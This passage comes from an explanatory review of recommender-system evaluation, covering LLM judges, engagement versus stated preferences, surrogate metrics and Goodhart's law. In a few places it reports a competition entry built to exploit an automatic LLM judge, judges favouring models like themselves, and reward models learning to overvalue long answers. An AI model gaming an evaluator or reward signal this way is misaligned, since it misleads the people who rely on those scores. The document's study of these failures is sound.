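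The comparison favors the judge on KuaiRec, because the gap in the training data for the test users and videos puts the ordinary test at a disadvantage. On Coat, the reference ranking is noisy because it relies on few ratings. A recommender that picks three of the 300 coats for each of 290 shoppers makes 870 recommendations, but only about 46 of them would be among the randomly chosen coats that those shoppers rated.

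The judge needs a reasonable amount of each user's history. When Que and colleagues gave it only a tenth of each shopper's history, or one or two coats, tau for nDCG@5 fell from 0.57 to −0.21. Computing time is less of a problem. Their main judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has downloadable weights and took about 0.09 seconds per video on four graphics cards. At that rate, judging 20 videos for each of KuaiRec's 1,411 test users takes about 43 minutes per recommender.

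### Why the ordinary test did better on KuaiRec this time

On KuaiRec, Que and colleagues found a weak positive relationship between the ordinary test and fuller feedback, but Parajuli and colleagues found a negative one. In the closest comparison, which uses nDCG@20 with videos watched twice, tau was 0.14 in the first study and −0.24 in the second.

The most likely reason is that the studies ranked different recommenders. Parajuli and colleagues included recommenders trained to predict watch time. These did best on the fuller feedback but scored close to zero on the ordinary test. The recommenders in Que and colleagues' study seem to learn only from which videos people watched.

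Suppose, for example, that four watch-time predictors rank above four other recommenders on the fuller feedback but below them on the ordinary test. Even if both tests rank the recommenders within each group in the same order, they agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 16, so tau is (12 − 16) / 28 = −0.14. Without the watch-time predictors, tau would be 1.

Chance may also explain some of the difference. The standard error of tau with eight systems is about 0.29, so 0.14 is compatible with a true value of −0.24. The studies also held out different amounts of data for testing, 30% of the records in one and five records per user in each round of the other.

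### Filling in missing labels

A judge can also supplement the held-out data instead of replacing it. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) collected the top 100 films from many recommenders for each of 500 MovieLens users. They kept the ratings each user had already given and had a language model, Llama 4 Scout, rate the other films using the user's rating history, a profile with instructions for judging, or both.

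Otero and Parapar first had a language model predict ratings that users had already given, using held-out ratings from the same log as the reference. The model's average error was between 0.6 and 1.1 stars, but recommenders ranked in almost the same order with the predicted ratings as with the real ones (tau of 0.98 or higher for nDCG).

Both rankings used the same set of rated films, which makes their agreement less impressive. Both also counted an unrated film as a failure, so a model that gave every rated film four stars might have produced much the same order. When the model also filled in the missing ratings, tau with the original ranking fell to about 0.8. We can't use the log to check whether the new ranking is better, because the labels were added to fill gaps in the log.

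Otero and Parapar therefore also checked whether the new labels made scores less dependent on popularity. With labels based on both the profile and the history, the tau correlation between recommenders' scores and the popularity of their recommendations fell by about 0.2 on MovieLens. On a set of 10,000 well-known books, the correlation rose for nDCG. They had expected no reduction there, because all the missing labels were for popular books. A weaker correlation with popularity is ambiguous evidence, because adding random labels would weaken it too.

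### Judging whole lists

Judging items one at a time misses the effect of variety and order. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) had language models compare two lists of ten news stories or songs. Models often favour whichever list comes first, so the researchers asked each question six times, three times in each order, and took the majority answer. They counted a three-three split as a tie.

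The models' choices were compared with a formula that combined nDCG, serendipity, novelty and diversity, computed from logs and item descriptions, rather than with anyone's opinion of a list. The model that agreed with this formula most often did so in 66% of comparisons, but it also tended to prefer one of two identical lists. More worryingly, the models agreed with the formula less often when the two lists' scores were further apart (correlations of −0.50 to −0.69). A good judge should find clear differences easier, but Bonin and colleagues take this result as a sign of good calibration.

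In a test with six recommenders, the judge's tau was 0.00, 0.40 and 0.40 under three different weightings of the formula, none of them statistically significant. Two off-policy estimators, which reweight logged behaviour, did much better when the formula favoured accuracy (0.80 and 1.00) but had negative taus when it favoured diversity. Bonin and colleagues emphasise that the judge was more stable, but a judge whose choices had nothing to do with any of the weightings would also be stable, with a tau near zero each time. Bonin and colleagues recommend using the judge to choose candidates for a live experiment and say that someone still needs to compare its rankings with a real A/B test.

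### Approving too much

Language models tend to approve recommendations too readily. In 17% of the Spotify ratings, the judge approved an episode that the listener did not think was a good fit. Newer models have the same tendency, at least in a related task. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, a 2026 paper on suggestions for improving software interfaces, reports a false positive rate of 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

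If a judge is equally lenient towards every recommender, their ranking stays the same but the differences between their scores shrink. Suppose 60% of System A's recommendations are good and 50% of System B's are, and the judge approves every good item and 60% of the bad ones. System A scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 and System B scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. System A's lead falls from ten points to four, which is harder to distinguish from noise. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language models judging document search were more lenient than people and had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems.

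Stricter instructions help only partly. When Que and colleagues removed the instruction to reject items by default, tau on Coat fell from 0.57 to 0.29 for nDCG@5 but rose from 0.40 to 0.50 for recall@5. Better models may help more. In the interface study, GPT-5.5's agreement with people reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.72 between human experts.

### A profile from a biased log

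A judge doesn't need held-out data, but its information about the user still comes from the log. If a service has never shown someone any jazz, the profile won't mention jazz, and the judge may reject a jazz album that the person would love. Some Spotify listeners said that their profiles were too narrow, reflected only recent listening, or left out favourite hosts. Sguerra, Lee and Epure (2025) also warn, in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, that profiles may be better for some users and kinds of music than for others.

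Profiles can also be so vague that they would fit a great many people. Otero and Parapar's example profile, for instance, describes a MovieLens user who likes action, adventure, science fiction and drama, especially films with complex storylines and iconic characters.

On the other hand, people often find these summaries accurate. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of users of a video platform. More than 80% said that a label written by a language model summarised part of their watch history very or extremely closely, and 71% said they were strongly interested in more videos on the topic. This supports using profiles to identify known interests, but it doesn't show that a judge can predict interests the person hasn't had a chance to develop.

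### Famous items

A language model is trained on far more text about *Star Wars* than about an obscure documentary, so it may approve famous films for nearly everyone. Otero and Parapar suspect that giving the model a list of films a person has rated makes this worse, because most of the titles are well known. A profile without titles might avoid the problem. In the MovieLens test, using the profile alone weakened the link between the model's labels and popularity, while using the list alone had mixed effects.

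Fame can't explain the results on Coat, because the judge was given only each coat's type, colour and intended gender. It remains a concern for films and books, where the judge could reintroduce the popularity bias that researchers hoped to remove.

### Recommenders built on similar models

More recommenders now use language models, and a language model acting as judge may favour those that resemble it. Balog and colleagues found a significant bias of this kind in document search. They also describe a competition entry built to exploit the automatic judge. It ranked 5th under that judge and 28th under human judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises against judging a system with a procedure that the system itself uses, or a closely related one. Using another company's model as the judge may not remove the bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models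 that behave like them.

Some of this self-preference may be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) points out that the usual measure doesn't distinguish bias from cases where the judge's own answer is better. For recommendations, telling the two apart requires users' opinions.

The tests on KuaiRec and Coat don't address this problem, because none of their recommenders used a language model. The Spotify study compared a recommender based mainly on podcasts' content with one based on listeners' behaviour. A judge that reads descriptions might favour the content-based one, but one pair of systems isn't enough to tell.

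### Matching a profile or pleasing a person

A recommendation can fit an accurate profile of a person without pleasing them. The Spotify listeners' opinions also depended on whether they knew the show, who hosted it and how varied the list was. Some wanted familiar podcasts and others wanted something new.

The difference shows in a test of PaperFlow, a system that recommends scientific papers. Wang, Tan and colleagues (*PaperFlow*, 2026) created 24 simulated researchers with written interests and recorded the papers each one selected. PaperFlow scored 70.9 out of 100 for agreement with these selections, compared with 33.5 for Scholar Inbox, the best existing system overall. When people rated the lists without knowing which system had made them, PaperFlow's lead was much smaller, at 65.6 to 55.6. Wang, Tan and colleagues say that the simulated labels are not human ground truth.

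Language models did worse still at predicting the satisfaction of actual users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), users assessed research reports personalised to them. Four LLM judges had the same background information as the users, including the users' papers, and six examples to learn from. The judges predicted what users liked no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. The study used reports rather than recommendation lists, but the judge's task is similar.

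Microsoft's experience with its search engine, Bing, suggests a way to improve language-model judges. Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft researchers tried several prompts and kept one whose verdicts agreed with feedback from the people who had made the searches. This judge did substantially better than outside human raters, and Microsoft continued to check it against trained assessors. A recommender company could choose a prompt the same way, using feedback from a satisfaction survey.

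Agreement with people's judgements is necessary but not sufficient for a better service, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026). In the paper, a video service used a judge to check short explanations of why it recommended each title, then ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play than members who saw none. Since the comparison was with no explanations, the test shows that the explanations were useful but not that the judge had picked the best ones.

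## Do clicks, watch time and retention show what users want?

Because it assigns users at random, an A/B test can show that a new recommender caused people to watch more, but not why they watched more or whether they are glad they did. Viewing is still only a proxy for what people want. A finished video adds the same watch time whatever the viewer's reason, and Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that someone may finish one because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true.

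A company that treats engagement (such as clicks, watch time and return visits) as evidence of what people want is relying on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. An impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user. After each item, such as a short video, the impulsive self wants another one with probability p, and the user then continues. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it is still interested with probability q. The user gives up W for every item, the value of whatever else they could have been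 doing.

The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net value of v − W. After that, the user continues only while the impulsive self wants more. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which brings no benefit and so has a net value of −W.

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, so both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for an invented user with v = 2 and W = 1.

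| Version of the app | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Even harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Hardest to put down | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the new versions lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14, so an A/B test on session length would score them the same. But one raises the user's net benefit by about 40% and the other lowers it by 40%. If engineers kept making the app harder to put down, sessions would grow until p reached about 0.91, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the value of p that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

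Content that is hard to put down may also be better, so impulsive appeal isn't always bad. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit rises at first, reaching 11 when p is 0.5 and the average session is 11 items. As p rises further, sessions lengthen to about 24 items, but the net benefit falls to zero.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which not everyone would accept. It also assumes that people can predict how much they will benefit from an average visit. It shows that longer use can coincide with lower welfare, but measuring how often this happens requires data on actual users.

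### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. One reason is that acting on a preference usually takes more time or effort than stating it. Watching a documentary takes two hours, while telling a survey that you like documentaries is easy and may make you look good. Intentions can also differ from behaviour, as with the Australian customers who put worthy films on their rental lists and then left them unwatched. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that stated preferences may not predict what people do, and that people may give the answers they think a researcher wants.

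Companies also record everyone's behaviour, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 60% of a service's members are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied members and 1% of dissatisfied members answer a survey. About 82% of respondents will be satisfied. If a worse version of the service lowers the share of satisfied members to 50% but also halves the response rate among dissatisfied members, the survey figure rises to about 86%.

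These are good reasons not to replace behaviour with surveys. But the argument that people give something up when they act is much stronger for some behaviour than for others. Renewing a subscription costs money, while a click takes a second or less, and someone may regret it almost immediately.

### What Twitter users engage with and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online work. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

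Overall, participants preferred the algorithm's tweets, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people also spent more time on the service with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm did better on both behaviour and stated preference. For political tweets, however, participants preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also a little happier.

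Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting top ten was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. The share of tweets hostile towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on stated preferences might therefore expose people to fewer opposing views. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the analysis can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with it or come back more often.

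Some kinds of engagement reflect people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts available to these users. People's own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

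For likes and reposts, the correlations with people's stated values were between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, they were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Epstein and colleagues cite a published version of the ranking code that gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If X uses weights like these, it could bring its feed closer to users' stated values by changing them, without running surveys. But the evidence about replies is limited, because the data contained only 961 labelled actions by 149 people. About 65 of those actions were replies, if replies were as common among them as in the data overall. Epstein and colleagues also didn't test whether the weight on replies causes the mismatch.

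### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested a recommender that aims for what people would ideally want (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained two models on the answers, one to predict actual preferences and the other to predict ideal ones.

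In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then got a recommendation for one of the other ten, chosen by one of the two models or at random. Participants said whether they would choose to read the recommended article, but everyone then had to read it so the researchers could compare reactions fairly. The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

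| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that measured clicks or asked people how much they enjoyed the article would choose the model of actual preferences. A company that asked whether people felt better off would choose the model of ideal preferences. Participants would also pay about 19% more per month for recommendations based on ideal preferences. Both models beat random recommendations on every outcome, so aiming at actual preferences was still much better than not personalising.

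The experiment is large, and Khambatta and colleagues registered their 11 predictions in advance, of which 10 were correct. But each person read only one recommended article, and saying that you would use a service again is different from using it. People could also have described themselves flatteringly, which would affect both the model and its test. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. People who like to think of themselves as readers of personal finance may say both that they would ideally read such articles and that reading one made them better off, and the study did not check whether anyone's finances improved.

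### How platforms use satisfaction surveys

Platforms can use surveys in ranking even though most users never answer one. They ask a small sample of users about a particular post, for example "How interested are you in this post?", and train a model to predict the answers from data they have on all users. The ranking system then adds the predicted answer, with some weight, to its predictions of clicks and other engagement.

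*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues' account of the workshop, participants agreed that many platforms already use non-engagement signals, such as survey answers, to rank content, and that doing so can improve retention. They also agreed that survey answers usually correlate with measures of a platform's integrity. Engagement still influences rankings most, partly because survey answers are scarce and harder to predict than engagement.

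Users can also state preferences without waiting for a survey. In October 2026, Meta introduced Facebook controls that let people describe their interests in their own words. Trattner notes that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. That leaves open which counts for more when the two conflict, such as when someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one.

### Curiosity and boredom

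Asking people can also help researchers test whether a new behavioural measure captures what they intended. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, propose a score for how curious an item will make someone:

C = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² / 2σ²)

Here g is the gap between the item and what the person already knows, f is how much they know about similar items (from 0 to 1), and τ is the gap size they have recently become used to. The constant σ controls how quickly curiosity falls on either side of its peak. Someone who knows nothing about jazz has f = 0, so they feel no curiosity about a jazz documentary. As they learn more, the peak gets higher and moves to smaller gaps.

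In the survey, 283 people each rated how curious they were about 15 films. The new score's correlation with their ratings was 0.64 when the gaps came from the survey's design, and 0.60 when the researchers' standard model computed them, as it would in an offline test. Three existing measures of related ideas had correlations between 0.59 and 0.61, so the new score's lead is small at best. Other ways of computing the gaps gave correlations from 0.25 to 0.62. The researchers had also picked films with a wide range of gaps, which tends to raise a correlation.

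Li and Tuzhilin then tested a simplified version of the score on a large Asian video platform, in a month-long experiment with 516,201 users in 2021. Adding the score to the existing recommender raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points and the share of recommended videos that people finished by 1.97 points. It also added 0.71 minutes of viewing per recommendation. That seems like a lot, because the average video lasts about three minutes and there were fewer than three extra clicks per 100 recommendations.

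The survey participants said how curious they were, and the live users clicked and watched, but neither group said whether the videos had been worth watching. This matters because a headline that withholds the key fact also makes people curious. More people finished the videos, which is some reassurance, but people may finish a disappointing video to find out how it ends.

Engagement can also differ from welfare because people get bored. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight explains an economic model from "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). In the model, people enjoy a style more as they become familiar with it, up to a point, and then tire of it. High engagement may therefore mean that a song is good or only that it is familiar, while low engagement may mean that a listener hasn't heard enough of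 a style to appreciate it.

Suppose a listener gets 6 units of enjoyment from each song in a familiar style. A new style gives her 3 units per song for the first ten songs and 8 units per song after that. A ten-song test favours the familiar style by 60 units to 30, but over 100 songs she gets more enjoyment from the new style, by 750 units to 600, even if she never tires of the familiar one. Knight argues that a modern recommender might similarly have dropped hip-hop in 1978, because listeners used to disco and funk needed time to come to like it.

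*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes simulations in which a recommender could predict engagement very accurately and still leave people bored, because its predictions were correct for listeners who kept hearing what it recommended. Moderate errors improved long-term satisfaction by introducing people to unfamiliar styles and giving them a rest from their favourites, but larger errors made things worse.

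Knight's results depend on the assumed enjoyment curve and use no listener data. In *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, Salvador (2026) adds that a platform could introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. Spotify has reported that a new podcast recommender increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in live tests, but these tests did not examine whether listeners became less bored.

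### Engagement that a recommendation adds

Netflix's work on counterfactual measurement addresses a narrower problem, which is how much engagement an item is responsible for. *Beyond Raw Engagement* points out that a good title can have a low click rate just because a new model shows it in a poor position. Netflix therefore estimates how much engagement it would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed its next choice instead. For systems with several stages, it uses

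added engagement = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is the engagement an item adds when it is eligible to appear, and universality is the probability that it is eligible. For example, a row of Korean thrillers might add four minutes of viewing per visit when eligible, but be eligible for only 5% of visits. A row of new releases might add half a minute and be eligible for 80%. Averaged over all visits, the thrillers add 0.2 minutes and the new releases add 0.4, even though the thrillers matter more to the people who can see them.

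The outcome here is still engagement. If a series kept people up later than they intended, it would add a lot of viewing, and all of it would count as a benefit under this method. The same limitation applies to an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in which improvements to the recommender increased total viewing and made users rely more on recommendations. Viewing shifted from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, but these results don't show whether users were happier with those.

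### Choosing a short-term metric from past experiments

Most companies care more about whether people are still using the service in six months than about this week's clicks, but they can't run every experiment for six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments at these companies last three days to three months. The companies then use short-term metrics as surrogates to predict the long-term effect, much as medical researchers use surrogate endpoints. A surrogate index predicts the long-term outcome from one or more short-term metrics.

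A company can build an index from past experiments that ran long enough to measure both short-term metrics and long-term retention. It finds the weights that best predict each experiment's effect on retention from its effects on the short-term metrics. Suppose each 1% increase in hours watched predicts a 0.1% increase in retention, and each 1% increase in the share of films that people finish predicts a 0.5% increase. If a new version raises hours by 2% but lowers the share finished by 1%, its predicted effect on retention is 0.1 × 2% − 0.5 × 1% = −0.3%, so the company would reject it even though people watched more.

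Netflix has built a proxy of this kind as a weighted sum of simpler metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past A/B tests to compare it with Netflix's old proxy, estimating how much the company's main metric would have gained if each had been used to decide what to launch. The estimated gain was larger with the new proxy, and Netflix adopted it.

Companies can also build an index from ordinary user records, without experiments, but this is riskier. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are more likely to still be watching in six months, so watch time and retention will be correlated even if getting someone to watch more does nothing for retention. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on how many adverts the music service Pandora should play. Estimates based on user records were often biased, and some had the wrong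 sign.

### Noise that the proxy and the outcome share

Experiments do not remove every false correlation, because random assignment never produces perfectly equal groups. If the group with the new version happens to include more keen viewers, its clicks and retention will both look better, even if the new version affects neither. Because both estimates come from the same people, their errors tend to go in the same direction, which raises the correlation between the two estimated effects.

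If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, then across many experiments

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

Suppose the true effects on clicks and on retention are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6. The covariance of the errors is 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4 and the variance of each estimate is 1 + 4 = 5, so the observed correlation is 2.4 / 5 = 0.48. Even if changes that raised clicks tended to lower retention, with a true correlation of −0.5, the observed correlation would be (−0.5 + 2.4) / 5 = 0.38. The company would then adopt clicks as its proxy for retention and tend to launch changes that lower retention.

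Running more experiments of the same size doesn't help, because they all have the same bias. Larger experiments do help: with 16 times as many users in each, the errors' standard deviation would fall to 0.5 and the observed correlation would be −0.28, which at least has the right sign. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) adapts several statistical corrections for experiments with small effects. As a simple illustration of how a correction can work, suppose researchers randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on retention in the other. The errors then come from different people, so they no longer create a false correlation.

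### Netflix's test on 200 experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked whether Netflix would make the same decisions after two weeks as after two months. The tests compared 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms with existing ones. For each user, the index predicted the average daily value of a metric over 63 days from its values on the first 14:

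predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the user's value on the first day, and so on. Netflix learned the weights from the same users' behaviour before the test, or from a similar test. It then compared the average predictions for the new and old versions.

The index and the two-month results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the two-month results. The launch decisions are more informative. Of every 100 versions that Netflix would have launched based on the two-month results, it would have launched 65 based on the index. It would also have launched about 17 others, none of which did significant harm over two months.

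Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because shorter tests let a company try more ideas. At 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, and two-week tests could in principle allow up to four times as many tests. But the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index and the outcome share some data, including its random errors. A stricter check of the index would use the first 14 days to predict only the later days.

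### When short-term and long-term effects disagree

The experts at the workshop agreed that a change rarely helps in the short term and hurts in the long term, or the reverse. Simply using the short-term version of the outcome is often hard to improve on. The exceptions are mostly changes to the quality of content, along with pricing and attempts to extract more money from players of games. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples:

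- Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube gave lower scores to videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.
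- Facebook began to send only relevant notifications. People spent less time on the service at first and more after a year.

These exceptions matter for judging what users want, because clickbait is a clear example of content that people click on but don't value. A surrogate could agree with long-term results in 95% of routine experiments and still fail on most changes to clickbait, if such changes are rare. It could also work for most users but fail for some groups. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a way to score an existing proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails.

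### Why retention leaves welfare open

The Facebook and YouTube results suggest that retention and long-term use can reveal problems that clicks don't. But even a perfect prediction of retention would not measure how much people benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep using a service as long as their net benefit is above zero, meaning that using it is better for them than not using it. The invented user above would stay with versions worth 14, 10, 6 or 1 to her, so retention would be the same for all four.

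Actual users may stay even then, because they don't notice how much time they lose or because their friends are on the service. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers had people stop using social media. The participants, all retained users until then, did not seem less happy afterwards, and some seemed happier. People may also leave a service that has done them good, such as a language course they have finished.

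A company could instead ask people after six months whether they are glad they use the service, and look for short-term metrics that predict the answer. The same methods would work, but the company would need many long experiments that included the survey. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn good surrogates even for the outcomes they already track.

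## What happens when a system is optimised against an unvalidated metric?

Most of the studies so far tested a metric on systems that already existed. Once a company adopts the metric, its engineers build new systems to score well on it, and the metric may stop matching users' preferences. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

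### Selecting on noise

Regressional Goodhart requires only random error. If a metric equals the true value plus noise, a system with a very high score probably has both a high true value and an error that raised its score.

Suppose a film service builds 100 candidate recommenders and picks the one with the highest nDCG@10. On average, the best of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If nDCG@10 has a correlation of 0.5 with members' satisfaction, and both are normally distributed, the winner's expected satisfaction is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, half as far above it as its score. Building 1,000 candidates would raise the best score to about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the expected satisfaction to 1.6.

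*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. A company that knows the correlation is 0.5 can halve its expectations.

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are.

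Suppose one candidate in 100 was accidentally trained on the held-out data, which adds ten standard deviations to its score without making it any better. Testing 100 candidates instead of ten raises the chance that a candidate with this fault wins from about 10% to 63%. The winner's expected satisfaction falls from about 0.70 to about 0.55, so the service would do better to test fewer candidates.

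### Leaving the range of past systems

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces systems unlike any that were used to check the metric. Suppose a share *a* of the items in a news feed are useful articles, a share *b* are sensational articles, and the rest are notices that nobody clicks. Each useful article gets one click and leaves the reader one unit better off, while each sensational article gets two clicks and leaves the reader one unit worse off.

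metric = a + 2b

value = a − b

| Feed | a | b | Metric (clicks) | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past system 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Past system 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Past system 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly optimised | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Fully optimised | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Past systems never used sensational articles, so clicks tracked value perfectly. A validation study would have found a correlation of 1, whether it covered three past systems or 3,000. An optimiser that is free to change b sets it to 1, which doubles the best past score and leaves readers worse off than if they had no feed. A correlation found in past systems may not hold for the systems that optimisation produces. Testing one feed with b at 0.1 would have revealed the problem, because clicks go up and value goes down.

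The relationship between a metric and what users prefer can also change once the metric passes some point. An extra half hour of viewing may be welcome to someone who watches an hour a day and harmful to someone who watches six. In milder cases the benefit levels off, as with saturation at Booking.com and the diminishing returns in Krauth and colleagues' simulation.

### Changing the metric without changing the goal

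Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a metric in a way that does not advance the goal. Members who rate many films may tend to stay subscribed, because both come from enthusiasm for films. If the service pesters everyone for ratings, it will collect more of them without making anyone more enthusiastic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to score answers may learn to score longer ones higher, and selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

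Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people exploit a metric for their own goals. If a video platform ranks videos by the share of viewers who finish them, creators have a reason to hold back the answer to the title's question until the last few seconds. The competition entry built to exploit an automatic judge is a real example. A metric can therefore work well for years while only the company knows about it, and stop working soon after outsiders find out.

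### Recommendations that create their own evidence

A recommender also influences the data that engineers use to evaluate it. Suppose 600 of a service's 1,000 visitors prefer comedies and 400 prefer thrillers. Visitors play the film shown on the home page 80% of the time if it is in their preferred genre and 40% of the time if it isn't. A system that shows everyone a comedy gets 480 + 160 = 640 plays, all of them comedies.

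The engineers then use this log to compare the existing system with a personalised one. Showing everyone a comedy matches all 640 plays, for a recall of 1. The personalised system matches only the 480 plays by people who prefer comedies, for a recall of 0.75. But the service would have got 800 plays if it had used the personalised system. The existing system has made people's tastes look alike in the log, so it appears to be the better choice even though it lost a fifth of the possible plays.

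Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this kind of feedback loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). When recommenders learned from users who had already received recommendations, users' choices became more alike without benefiting them more. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how large the effect is on a real service, where people also hear about films from friends and reviews.

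The same loop can affect a learned reward, in which engineers use one model's predictions of what a user will like to train another model. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) warns that reward models often learn from feedback shaped by exposure bias, popularity and earlier recommenders.

### Metrics as training rewards

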